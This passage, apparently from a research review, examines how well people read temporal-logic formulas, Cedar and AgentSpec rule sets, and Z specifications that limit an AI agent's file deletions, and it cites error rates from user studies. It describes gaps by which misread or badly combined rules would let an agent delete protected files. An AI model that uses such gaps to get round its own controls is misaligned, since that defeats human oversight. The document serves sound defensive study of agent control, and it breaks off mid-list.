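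Rewriting a formula into an equivalent form can make it easier to read, but this is riskier on finite traces. On infinite traces, ¬X delete and X ¬delete are equivalent, but in the last state of a finite trace, the first is true and the second is false. If the company wants no deletion immediately after a stop command, G(stop → ¬X delete) expresses this correctly, but G(stop → X ¬delete) also rejects any session that ends with the stop command.

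The symposium group got 21% of yes-or-no questions about such equivalences wrong, although the symposium was devoted to finite-trace logic. Students who had recently heard a lecture on the subject got only 7% wrong. A reviewer has to know whether the checking software uses finite or infinite traces, which the formula doesn't show.

### Reading compared with writing

In both studies, every group made more errors when writing formulas than when describing them in English.

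| Group | People | Wrong descriptions | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: students | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| 2022: researchers | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| 2022: students thinking aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| 2024: students of finite-trace logic, first class | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| 2024: students of finite-trace logic, second class | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| 2024: symposium group | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| 2024: beginners, before a lecture | 31 | 48% | 66% |
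| 2024: beginners, after a lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The groups had different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium group did worse than the students of finite-trace logic, but this doesn't show that the students knew more. The students did the test as homework after lectures on the subject, while the symposium attendees had 15 minutes.

The table's scores for descriptions probably overstate people's understanding, so they are less encouraging than they look for reviewers, who read formulas instead of writing them. Someone can turn red U green into "red is on until green is on" word for word without knowing exactly what U requires. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about traces partly for this reason. Similarly, a reviewer can acceptably paraphrase (¬delete) U approve as "no deletion until an approval" without having decided whether the approval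 has to come.

Another formula in the 2022 study was

G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)).

Several people described the formula as "red blinks forever". It requires red to blink once red has come on, but it is vacuously true if red never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided the error if the test had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. Something similar may have happened in the capture-the-flag game, where participants seem to have stopped once they found a winning plan.

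*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) argues that inspecting a temporal formula can be as hard as writing one. This is consistent with the table, because a reviewer has to do more than describe the formula. To notice that F(delete ∧ X G ¬delete) allows earlier deletions, a reviewer has to think of what a correct formula would contain, which is much of the work of writing it.

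Mendoza and colleagues also say that judging one trace is often easier than judging a whole specification. The symposium group's results support this, with errors on only 8% of traces. But Siu and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2022 data suggests that people may do worse on traces that violate the formula. Reviewers need to recognize those traces to notice that a rule is too restrictive.

### What the error rates imply for a review

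The researchers' error rates in the 2022 study give a rough estimate of how many wrong formulas a reviewer could catch. Suppose engineers write 100 formulas and get 28 wrong, and a reviewer misreads 15 of the 100. If the misreadings are unrelated to the engineers' mistakes, about four of them fall on wrong formulas, and the reviewer can catch the other 24. If the reviewer shares the engineers' misconceptions, all 15 misreadings could fall on wrong formulas, leaving only 13 to catch.

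The estimate optimistically assumes that a reviewer who reads a wrong formula correctly will also reject it. But a reviewer who misreads a wrong formula won't always approve it, because the formula may still look wrong as they misread it.

Neither study measured how often an author and a reviewer make matching errors. Implicit always is the most likely match, because people often made this error when writing formulas and also made it when reading them. Seven of the 58 formulas that researchers wrote in 2022 had this error, as did five of their 87 descriptions. Weak until is harder to assess because it rarely showed up in the formulas people wrote, and someone can have this misconception and still write a correct formula. For example, the unnecessary F blue in (red U blue) ∧ F blue suggests that the writer doesn't know U already requires blue to come on.

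Real reviews differ from these tests in ways that could raise or lower the error rates. The tests used tiny formulas, and each state recorded only three facts, such as which of three lights were on. Greenman and colleagues expect more problems with complicated formulas. The deletion rule has to represent files, people and approvals that may lapse. Even the version above, which leaves all of these out, has four temporal operators.

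The participants also had no access to a solver, which can produce example traces or compare two formulas. An engineer with such a tool might notice many of these errors. But verification produces a counterexample only when the system violates the formula. For example, an agent that deletes several files and then stops satisfies F(delete ∧ X G ¬delete), so an engineer with the implicit prefix misconception who checked the agent against that formula would get no counterexample.

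A later experiment by Prasad and colleagues suggests that people often know which behavior they want even when they can't express it in LTL. It reused three requirements from the earlier tests, including "red is on in exactly one state". People trained in LTL had written correct formulas for these requirements 43% of the time in the 2022 study and 44% in the 2024 study. In the new experiment, 50 online workers, most of whom presumably had no knowledge of LTL, marked traces as fitting the English description or not, without seeing any formulas. Software used their answers to choose among three to nine candidate formulas, and chose the correct one 56% of the time.

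The comparison somewhat favors the online workers, because the correct formula was always among their candidates, while the trained people had to come up with it themselves. The workers were clearly better only on the "exactly one state" requirement, where the implicit prefix error occurs. The differences on the other two requirements were too small to be conclusive. Overall, the workers failed to reach the correct formula in 44% of cases, so judging traces one at a time did not remove the difficulty, even for single-sentence requirements.

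## Rule sets with exceptions and priorities

Each formula so far states a whole requirement. Developers often write an agent's limits as a list of short rules instead, some permitting things and others forbidding them, and software works out the result. Each rule is easier to read than a nested temporal formula, but the reviewer also has to know how the rules combine.

A rule has an effect, such as permit or forbid, and conditions that determine when it applies. Some languages add a trigger, an event that makes the software check the rule, such as an agent's attempt to run a command. The rule set also needs a default outcome for when no rule applies, and a precedence method for when a permit rule and a forbid rule both apply.

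### One list of rules, several policies

Suppose the file company uses three rules and refuses any deletion that no rule permits:

1. Permit the agent to delete a file if a person has approved the deletion.
2. Forbid the agent to delete payroll files.
3. Permit the agent to delete files in the temporary folder.

The payroll rule can conflict with either of the others. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways to settle such conflicts. Precedence can go to the forbid rule, the more specific rule or the most recent one. Firewalls commonly let the author rank the rules, so that the first match in the list wins.

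| File | Matching rules | Forbid wins | First match wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, approved | 1 | Allows | Allows |
| Payroll record, approved | 1, 2 | Refuses | **Allows** |
| Payroll export in the temporary folder, not approved | 2, 3 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Contract, not approved | None | Refuses | Refuses |

If the engineer moves the temporary-folder rule to the top, "first match wins" also lets the agent delete the payroll export. The three rules can be ordered in six ways, which produce four different policies. Only the two orders that start with the payroll rule give the same results as "forbid wins". Specificity would not settle either conflict, because payroll files are neither a subset nor a superset of approved files or temporary ones.

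When forbid wins, the order of the rules makes no difference. The agent may do whatever lies in

(P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ …) − (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …),

where each P is the set of actions that one permit rule covers and each F is the set that one forbid rule covers. To confirm that the payroll files are safe, a reviewer only has to find one forbid rule that covers them all. Confirming that the agent can delete an approved draft takes more work, because any forbid rule in the set might block it. "Forbid wins" therefore makes it easier to rule out dangerous permissions than to notice that the rules block useful work. When the first match wins, the reviewer has to read every earlier rule to answer either question.

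### Cedar and AgentSpec

In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it ("forbid wins"), and requests are refused unless a rule permits them. Amazon designed Cedar for applications with many users, but developers now use it for agents too. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates an agent's instructions into Cedar.

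*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* lists human readability as an advantage of a policy language, citing Amazon. In the paper's system, software checks the rules for contradictions and another language model judges whether they match the instructions.

In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) compared the Cedar language with two others and found its policies at least as readable, but they call that finding subjective. Their experiments covered what the language can express, how fast it runs and how well software can analyze it, but did not test readers.

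*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language designed for agents. Each rule names a trigger, the conditions to check, and an enforcement, which can stop the agent, ask the user, make the model re-examine its plan or carry out a preset action. A rule for the file company could apply whenever the agent is about to run code, check the code for destructive commands, and ask the user before going ahead if it finds any. The agent proceeds if no rule applies, so a forgotten rule makes the policy too permissive, unlike in Cedar, where a forgotten permit makes the policy too restrictive.

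Wang and colleagues call their language "human-readable yet formal", but they did not test whether people understand rules written in it. They tested whether the rules prevent unsafe actions, whether AI can write them, how widely each rule applies and how much time the checks take. Their results provide little evidence about deletion, because the agent ran no code in any of the 30 tests that told it to delete sensitive files, which left the rules nothing to stop.

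AgentSpec applies every rule whose conditions hold. Its definition gives no order of priority, but read literally, it makes the result depend on the order in which the rules are applied. If one rule stops the agent and another then makes the model re-examine its plan, the re-examination adds a new action and the agent carries on, whereas in the reverse order the agent stops. The software may well handle this sensibly, but a reviewer could not tell from the rules alone.

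### Exceptions and "unless"

Suppose the company wants to let the agent delete old payroll files when the finance department agrees. Adding a permit rule would have no effect in Cedar, because the payroll rule would still win. The engineer has to put the exception into the forbid rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
when { resource.isPayroll }
unless { context.financeApproved };
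```

Cedar negates the condition after "unless", so this rule applies to payroll files that finance has not approved for deletion. Once finance approves, the rule no longer applies, but another rule still has to permit the deletion. If the approval rule counts only a manager's approval, the agent has to refuse a deletion that finance alone has approved. A reviewer could easily miss this, because in English "no deleting payroll files unless finance approves" suggests that finance's approval is enough.

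An exception in a permit rule can cause more harm. The engineer might drop the payroll rule and instead write "permit the deletion of approved files unless they are payroll files." The agent can then delete the payroll export in the temporary folder, because the temporary-folder rule has no such exception. Both remaining rules look reasonable on their own. An exception limits only the rule that contains it, while a separate forbid rule limits all permits, including any that the company adds later.

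Cutler and colleagues give an example of an exception that covers too much. In their to-do application, one rule lets all users create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. A shorter version replaces both with a single permit rule that excludes interns, which also stops interns from seeing their own lists. Cedar's analysis software finds the difference by comparing the two versions, but a reviewer who has only the shorter version cannot make that comparison.

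Errors in the data can also cancel a prohibition. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule that raises an error. If the payroll rule checks a file's department and none is recorded, Cedar ignores the rule, and a permit may allow the deletion. Cedar can detect most such problems in advance if the developers describe their data in a schema, but a reviewer can't see them in the text of the rule.

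### Errors within a rule and between rules

A reviewer can misread a single rule even if it never conflicts with another. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, ran two user studies on the if-then rules that people write to automate their homes. Participants interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a given behavior. Huang and Cakmak attribute these problems partly to the difference between events, which happen at a moment, and states, which last. For example, "If the disk is nearly full, delete an old draft" could mean to delete one draft when the disk becomes nearly full, or to keep deleting drafts for as long as it stays nearly full.

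Rules can also look right because their conditions have reassuring names. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write AgentSpec rules, some rules meant to protect critical configuration files recognized only the files and folders mentioned in the examples. The fault was in the code behind the condition, so someone who read only the rule would have missed it. Yan found a similar problem with software that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as "delete". In a simulation, a rule that banned a category failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

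Rules can conflict even when each one does exactly what its author intended. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues give the example of two smart-home rules with the same trigger, where one locks a door and the other unlocks it. The owner may believe the door is locked when it isn't. Checking each rule against its description would not reveal the conflict.

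McCall and colleagues asked 447 online participants to write policies, identify undesirable patterns in rules and correct errors. Success rates for writing a policy ranged from over 90% in some scenarios to zero in others, so an average would be a poor guide to any particular rule set. Participants also did not always object to the patterns that checking tools flag, so when a tool finds two rules that conflict, someone still has to decide whether the result is a problem.

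*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) reports a study in which 153 participants predicted what home-automation rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, involving control flow, timing or mistaken expectations. For most kinds, participants predicted the behavior less accurately when the bug was present. This is a problem for review because reviewers most need to understand the flawed rules. However, some of the ten kinds occur within a single rule, so the result does not measure how well people notice conflicts between rules.

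Zancanaro et al. (2022) found some evidence that people were better at identifying rules that failed to produce the desired situation when given an explanation of how the software evaluates rules.

These studies are relevant to AgentSpec because its rules also have triggers and conditions. They give reason to expect that reviewers will sometimes confuse events with states and overlook conflicts, but they don't establish an error rate for agent rules. Professional reviewers may do better than home-automation users, who are often not programmers. The reviewer's task is also different, because an agent chooses its own actions and the rules only restrict them, whereas a lamp does only what its rules tell it to do. Someone checking an agent's rules therefore has to consider actions that no rule mentions.

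### When the precedence method changes

Reeder and colleagues tested precedence directly. They recruited 54 students in technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. The students managed permissions on a simulated file server with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Each student used one of three systems, with 18 students per system.

The first system used a grid that displayed who could actually access each file. When rules conflicted, the more specific one applied, or the denial if neither was more specific. The second system had the same grid but used the Windows precedence method. Under that method, a rule about a file overrides one about its folder, but a denial to a group overrides a permission for one of its members on the same file. The third system used the Windows method with the ordinary Windows permissions window.

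| What the student had to achieve | Grid, specific rule wins | Grid, Windows method | Windows window and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a user's access when his new group has none (Charles) | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Let a group's denial override a user's own access (Kent) | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Keep a user out of a folder when his group may read a file in it (Lance) | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Let a user read such a file (Adria) | 61% | 83% | 39% |
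| Give access to a user whose group has none (Jana) | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| The same, with other names and files (Pablo) | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six tasks | 70% | 42% | 33% |

The first two systems had the same interface, so the precedence method explains the difference between 70% and 42%. The published version, *More than skin deep* (2011), reports significant differences in five of the six tasks.

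Some of these failures don't bear on review, because a reviewer only has to see a problem, not fix it. In Jana's task, students using the Windows method could add a rule granting her access, but the group's denial still overrode it. The grid showed that she had no access, so many of these students may have seen the problem without finding a way to fix it.

Lance's task is closer to a false acceptance. Under the Windows method, he could still read the gradebook after the student removed him from a group. Adding a denial on that file would have fixed this. With the grid, 39% of students completed the task correctly, compared with none using the ordinary window. Some of the failures may have had other causes, because Reeder and colleagues also marked a task wrong if the student made unnecessary changes.

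Reeder and colleagues prefer specificity because policy authors can correct an unwanted result by adding a more specific rule. They acknowledge the risk in Kent's task, where a user keeps access that the group's denial should have removed. For an agent that can delete payroll records, this risk is a strong argument for letting forbid rules win. They respond to such arguments by saying that people who cannot get the policy they want may settle for one more permissive than necessary.

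These results concern file permissions, so they are closer to the company's case than the home-automation results are. They show that the precedence method can greatly affect how well people manage a rule set, even when the interface stays the same. But they don't establish how often a reviewer of agent rules would make mistakes, because the students wrote rules instead of reviewing them, and although the experimenter warned them that rules combine, nobody explained the precedence method. Most of the tasks also depended on conflicts between rules for a user and rules for a group. A policy for a single agent would have fewer of those and more conflicts between conditions, such as "approved" and "payroll".

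### People and rules for agents

Newer systems try to spare reviewers the work of combining rules. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) warn that rules that each look reasonable can together permit or deny requests in ways no author intended. In their system, a person or a language model approves small pieces, each stating one requirement. Software combines the pieces into limits on what the final policy must and may allow, and checks the policy against those limits. If one requirement allows a request that another denies, the system sends the conflict back for review instead of letting the forbid rule override the other unnoticed.

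The reviewer still has to judge how the requirements relate. Vatsa and colleagues use the example of a music app where band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The reviewer has to confirm that the embargo applies to the producer too, and also check the vocabulary. A rule that allows anyone with the role "band member" would also let members of other bands download tracks, and no later check would detect this. Their worked example used a language model as the reviewer, so it doesn't show how well human reviewers would do.

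*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a person reviews only the rules that automatic checks have flagged. Those checks look for rules that misrepresent their source sentences, so two conflicting rules could both pass if each was translated accurately.

Recent experiments with agent permissions have measured which rules people choose, not whether they can predict what a set of rules will do. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), for example, reports that fewer people let an agent share their data after it made mistakes. In Yan's experiment, 35 people without software backgrounds chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 29 of the 35 about deletion.

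An "ask" rule postpones the choice between permitting and forbidding an action, so it may be less cautious than it looks. People with standing rules blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond their requests, while people who decided on each action separately blocked 60%. Yan's design cannot establish the reason for this difference. One of those actions was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which 17 of the 29 people asked about it under an "ask" rule approved.

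## Which features predict a wrong judgment

A company with hundreds of rules can't ask several people to study every one closely. If it knew in advance which rules a reviewer was likely to misread, it could rewrite those rules or give them to someone else. Vinter and colleagues used the data from their experiment on conditionals in Z to build a statistical model for making this kind of prediction.

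### A model for conditionals

The model estimates the probability that someone draws the right conclusion from a conditional, based on the type of inference, whether the material is realistic or abstract, and the reader's self-rated expertise (novice, proficient or expert).

The model is a logistic regression, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a correct answer. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, z, are their natural logarithm.

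| Feature | Compared with | Coefficient | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Expert | −1.7765 | × 0.17 |
| Proficient | Expert | −0.0207 | × 0.98 |
| Modus ponens | Affirming the consequent | 2.9167 | × 18.5 |
| Denying the antecedent | Affirming the consequent | 0.8610 | × 2.4 |
| Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | 0.7010 | × 2.0 |
| Abstract material | Realistic material | −0.8794 | × 0.42 |

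The model's constant, 2.4588, is the average log-odds over all combinations of features. To get the value for one combination, Vinter and colleagues add the coefficients that apply and subtract the average coefficient for each feature. These averages are −0.5991 for expertise, 1.1197 for inference and −0.4397 for material, which add up to 0.0809. So

z = 2.4588 + (the coefficients that apply) − 0.0809, and p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

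Suppose an expert reads delete → approved and learns that a file has no approval. Concluding that the agent does not delete the file takes a modus tollens with realistic material, so only one coefficient applies:

z = 2.4588 + 0.7010 − 0.0809 = 3.0789, which gives p = 95.6%.

Now suppose a novice reads the same rule with letters in place of names, p → q, and learns that q is true. The correct answer is that nothing follows about p. For this reader,

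z = 2.4588 − 0.8794 − 1.7765 − 0.0809 = −0.2780, which gives p = 43.1%.

The same calculation gives the other predictions for experts and novices. Those for proficient readers are within half a percentage point of the experts'.

| Inference | Expert, realistic | Expert, abstract | Novice, realistic | Novice, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 99.5% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 93.3% |
| Denying the antecedent | 96.2% | 91.4% | 81.2% | 64.2% |
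| Modus tollens | 95.6% | 90.0% | 78.6% | 60.4% |
| Affirming the consequent | 91.5% | 81.7% | 64.6% | 43.1% |

### How well the model predicts

According to Vinter and colleagues, the model classifies 87.8% of the answers correctly, or 562 of 640 (40 participants with 16 tasks each). But about 85% of all answers were correct, so predicting "correct" every time would have classified about 542 correctly.

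The model gains so little because it nearly always makes the same prediction, that the judgment will be correct. With the usual 50% cutoff, it predicts an error for only one of the 24 combinations of expertise, inference and material: a novice affirming the consequent with abstract material.

The coefficients can't explain even a gain of 20 answers. The 20 people in the abstract group each did four tasks on affirming the consequent. If all of them had been novices and 43% of their 80 answers had been correct, predicting an error every time would have gained only 11 answers. Either novices did much worse on these tasks than the model predicts, or one of the published figures is wrong.

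Predicting individual errors is hard when errors are rare. A company could instead use the model to rank formulas by predicted accuracy, and get a second reader for those at 60% but not for those at 99%. For this purpose, it matters more whether people do worse on formulas where the model predicts lower accuracy.

Expertise, the type of inference and the material together account for 18% of the variance in correctness, by Vinter and colleagues' measure. Judging by how much each improved the model's fit, expertise contributes just under half of this, the type of inference slightly less and the material about a tenth. A model of right and wrong answers can't reach 100% even if its probabilities are perfect, but 18% still leaves room for large differences between people who gave themselves the same expertise rating.

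Both the 87.8% and the 18% are probably too favorable, because Vinter and colleagues scored the model on the answers they used to fit it. They call the model tentative and report no test on new readers. The 640 answers also contain less information than answers from 640 separate people would. If this study had the same share of novices as all four studies together, the large coefficient for novices is based on about ten people.

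The model also assumes that abstract material lowers the odds by the same factor for every inference, but Vinter and colleagues' own analysis of variance suggests that the effect of the material depends on the inference. The predictions in the table are therefore not accurate to the number of decimal places shown.

### Comparing features of the specification

The 1998 paper by Vinter and colleagues does not contain the result that Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer cite it for, a strong correlation between the number of implications (conditionals) in a Z specification and the number of defects. The paper measured errors in reasoning, not defects in specifications, and did not compare specifications with different numbers of conditionals.

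In Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's results, accuracy dropped from 83% to 66% when one conditional contained another. This suggests that nesting causes errors, though the nested formulas also contained more conditionals. Several separate conditionals might be much easier to read than one inside another.

Polarity, meaning which parts of a rule are negative, had less effect in Z than experiments in English would suggest. Accuracy varied only from 81% to 88%, and *Conditional reasoning in language and logic* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) concludes that everyday errors carry over to formal reasoning only "under certain circumstances". The small difference may partly be due to averaging. Negative conclusion bias depends on the conclusion of an inference, not the rule. With p → q, it makes readers more likely to accept both modus tollens, which is valid, and denial of the antecedent, which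 is invalid. Averaging accuracy over all inferences from that rule partly cancels these effects.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students did worst on operations whose specifications left something out, with 63% of answers correct. In Z, if the specification of an operation that may change the state does not mention a variable, the operation can give that variable any value. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as programs, in which a variable keeps its value until an instruction changes it.

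An engineer might specify an operation for the file company by writing only that the draft no longer exists afterwards. A reviewer with a programmer's habits would assume that the payroll records still exist, but the specification also allows the operation to delete them. A count of symbols or conditionals would not reveal this fault. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer recommend specifying what an operation does in every case.

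Realistic names can help or mislead. Participants scored higher on conditionals when the names were realistic, but lower on many tasks in Vinter and colleagues' other studies. Even in the conditionals experiment, Vinter and colleagues saw signs that realistic material made some inferences easier but also caused belief bias, a tendency to accept conclusions because they are believable.

This suggests that names help when the reader's expectations agree with the formula. A reader who expects approval to come before deletion will read delete → approved correctly. With G(delete → F approve), the same reader may not notice that approval can come after deletion. Someone reading G(p → F q) has no reason to assume that q comes first.

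Whether a specification is correct can also predict whether reviewers judge it accurately. Siu and colleagues found a large effect, but the 2024 follow-up did not. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, programmers did much better on correct assertions than on incorrect ones.

A company can't use correctness to decide which specifications need more attention, because it doesn't yet know which are wrong. But it can account for reviewers' different accuracy on correct and flawed specifications when it interprets a verdict. A rejection changes the probability of a flaw more than an approval does. If 20% of assertions are flawed, approval by one of those programmers lowers the probability of a flaw to 15%, while rejection raises it to 32%.

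### Why length and nesting can fail to predict errors

In Siu and colleagues' regression, neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting predicted errors. Hurley and colleagues also found no significant effect, using specifications of 43 to 97 symbols, although four participants complained about nesting. These findings seem hard to reconcile with Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's result and with the catalog of LTL misconceptions, which links errors to particular constructs.

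The difference arises partly because length and depth are crude measures of difficulty. The formula delete → approved is shorter and less deeply nested than G(delete → approved), but people are likely to assume the missing G and misread it. GF complete and FG complete have the same length and depth but different meanings. Symbol counts will predict errors poorly if short formulas can contain difficult constructs and long formulas can contain easy ones.

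Siu and colleagues' specifications also covered a narrow range of complexity, with at most 49 symbols and a depth of 2 to 4. Accuracy was 45%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall on harder specifications.

The tendency to approve can also hide the effect of complexity. Suppose nesting raises the share of formulas people misread from 17% to 34%, as Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's figures suggest. Suppose also that half of the specifications are valid, and that reviewers always give the right verdict when they read a formula correctly and are right half the time when they misread it. Accuracy then falls from 91.5% to 83%, which is half as many percentage points as the rise in misreading.

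Now suppose that in half of all cases, the reviewer stops at the first acceptable plan and approves, and that these approvals are right half the time, however complicated the formula is. Overall accuracy then falls only from about 71% to 66.5%, so a difference of 17 percentage points in reading accuracy produces a difference of about 4 points in verdict accuracy.

Siu and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of 4 points. Their participants gave 1,860 answers, but these covered only 60 cases. Length and depth are properties of the case, so the number of cases limits the comparison. If accuracy on individual cases had a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 30 simpler cases with 30 more complex ones would give a standard error of about 5 points. The real standard deviation may be larger. Across five short functions, the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study recognized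 between 10% and 82% of the incorrect assertions.

Siu and colleagues also suspect that stronger influences hid the effect of complexity. Their results don't establish that complexity is harmless, especially in specifications longer than the ones they tested.

Studies of single formulas can detect smaller effects because they control more variables. Vinter and colleagues tested every combination of four inferences and four polarities, and scored each inference separately. A participant who misread a rule usually got the answer wrong, whereas someone judging a whole specification can misread part of it and still reach the right verdict.

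### Comparing features of the reviewer

In the experiment on conditionals, people with more years of Z experience gave more correct answers (a correlation of 0.41), as did people who rated their own expertise higher (0.45). Siu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity with formal methods and accuracy on whole specifications, but the 2024 follow-up found no significant effect.

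These correlations don't establish that experience helps more with single inferences than with whole specifications. With so few participants, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.11 to 0.64 for years of Z experience and 0.03 to 0.50 for familiarity, so the true correlations could be the same.

According to Siu and colleagues' summary of Vinter's thesis, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In the 1998 paper by Vinter and colleagues, however, self-rated expertise correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy than years of experience did, and it is the measure they used in their model.

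Novices did worse than both proficient readers and experts. The difference between proficient readers and experts is less clear. Experts did almost no better in the model, but the data are compatible with an expert having anywhere from 0.4 to 2.5 times a proficient reader's odds of a correct answer. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether expertise stops helping once a reader is proficient.

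Vinter and colleagues' experiments show little about the value of a logic course, because 110 of the 120 participants had already studied formal logic. Among Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students, final results in the specification course correlated at 0.69 with scores on the reading test. Good students did well on both, so the correlation doesn't show how much the course improved anyone's reading. Siu and colleagues' regression showed an effect of general education, but a simpler rank correlation was not significant.

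Experience may reduce the number of errors without changing the kinds of errors reviewers make. In *Little Tricky Logic*, researchers described LTL formulas more accurately than students, but both groups made similar errors. Replacing a student reviewer with a researcher would probably reduce misreadings, but the researcher might still share a misconception with the engineer who wrote the specification.

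Reviewers' confidence predicts very little about whether their judgments are wrong. Even among Siu and colleagues' participants who were unfamiliar with formal methods, confidence was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones (d = 0.12). If confidence ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of this size would mean that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

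Hurley and colleagues found that people with more experience in science and engineering were more confident in their answers, and that this correlation was higher for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32). A company that trusts its most confident reviewer may therefore be selecting for a technical background rather than a correct reading of the specification.

The time a reviewer spends might be more useful, and the company can record it without asking anyone. Programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study took longer when they caught an incorrect assertion than when they approved one. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found no significant correlation between time and correctness, though they report that ongoing work with slightly larger specifications did find one. But if reviewers know that the company uses their times, they may just leave the window open longer.

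Experiments on temporal logic have tested few of these features. Z has no operators for "eventually" or "until", so results from Z may not hold for rules that use them.

| Feature | Evidence that it predicts errors | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Type of inference from a conditional | Strong: 98% correct for modus ponens, 73% for the hardest inference | Z and ordinary language |
| Polarity of a conditional | Weak: accuracy between 81% and 88% | Z and ordinary language |
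| Negated "and" | Strong in English (18% correct), but few everyday errors with "and" and "or" carried over to Z | Z and ordinary language |
| Quantifier order | Moderate: mathematics students often reverse "there exists … for every" | Ordinary language only |
| Temporal operator | Strong: about half of 57 students confused "until" with "weak until" | Temporal logic |
| Number of conditionals | None that separates number from nesting | Z |
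| Nesting | Mixed: accuracy fell from 83% to 66% in Z, with no significant effect on whole specifications | Z and temporal logic |
| Length | No significant effect in either experiment | Temporal logic |
| Omitted cases | Moderate: 63% correct among 25 students | Z |
| Realistic names | Mixed: helped with conditionals, hurt on many other tasks | Z and ordinary language |
| Specification is wrong | Mixed: large effect in 2023, none in 2024 | Temporal logic, also Python assertions |
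| Years of experience | Moderate: correlation of 0.41 with accuracy | Z |
| Familiarity or self-rated expertise | Mixed: correlations of 0.45 in Z and 0.28 in temporal logic, with no significant effect in 2024 | Z and temporal logic |
| Coursework | Course results predict reading scores (0.69), but this doesn't isolate the effect of the course | Z |
| Confidence | Very weak: nearly the same for right and wrong answers | Temporal logic, also Python assertions |
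| Time spent | Mixed: longer when programmers caught an error, no significant correlation in Z | Z, also Python assertions |

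## Whether training makes reviewers more accurate

If the file company can't hire experienced reviewers, it can train the ones it has. Psychologists have tried several ways of teaching people to reason better, mostly using problems much simpler than a specification. In 2024, Hurley and colleagues tested one teaching method on whole specifications.

### Courses in logic and mathematics

Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986) found that training in logic did not significantly improve people's performance on four of Wason's selection tasks. In these tasks, people choose which cards to turn over to test a conditional rule, as a reviewer would choose which logs to open. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, describe the training as 40 hours on the logic of the conditional, including all four inferences and the difference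 between "if" and "if and only if".

Nisbett adds in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* that a logic course does not improve undergraduates' reasoning about everyday conditionals. Two years of graduate study in philosophy don't either, though they make people better at finding damaging counterarguments. That skill may be more useful to a reviewer than reasoning about conditionals, because the reviewer has to think of a trace that the formula allows but the company would not want.

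Attridge and Inglis note that some researchers doubt whether the selection task measures conditional reasoning, and their own study asked about inferences directly. They followed students in England, aged about 16, through the first year of advanced courses. Of these students, 44 were taking mathematics and 38 were taking English literature without mathematics. At the start and end of the year, each student judged 32 abstract inferences, eight of each of four kinds. Only the mathematics students changed significantly, and the table gives their changes as Cohen's d.

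| Inference | Does it follow? | Change in how often mathematics students accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Yes | +0.41 |
| Denying the antecedent | No | −0.61 |
| Affirming the consequent | No | −0.47 |
| Modus tollens | Yes | −0.45 |

The students committed fewer fallacies, but they also became less willing to draw a valid inference. After such a year, a reviewer reading delete → approved would be less likely to think that the agent must delete the file if it has approval, but also less likely to work out that the agent must not delete the file without approval.

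Attridge and Inglis attribute this pattern to what the students practiced. The course taught no conditional logic, and only one of 929 exam questions set over three years contained an explicit "if … then". But solving an equation means reasoning forward from an assumption to its consequences, as modus ponens does, and students seldom need to reason backward until they meet proof by contradiction. Overall, their answers moved toward the material conditional (d = 0.49), but more strongly toward Wason's "defective" reading (d = 0.88), which treats a conditional as irrelevant when its if-part is false.

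The students chose their own subjects, so the mathematics course may not have caused the whole change, although the change remained after Attridge and Inglis adjusted for earlier grades and two tests of thinking ability. Their final test was at the end of the course, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted.

### Lessons about permission and obligation

Cheng and her co-authors thought that people reason with rules for familiar kinds of situations instead of general rules of logic. One such set of rules, which Cheng and Holyoak (1989) call a permission schema, covers actions that have a precondition. Applied to the deletion rule, it has four parts:

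- If the agent deletes a file, it must have approval.
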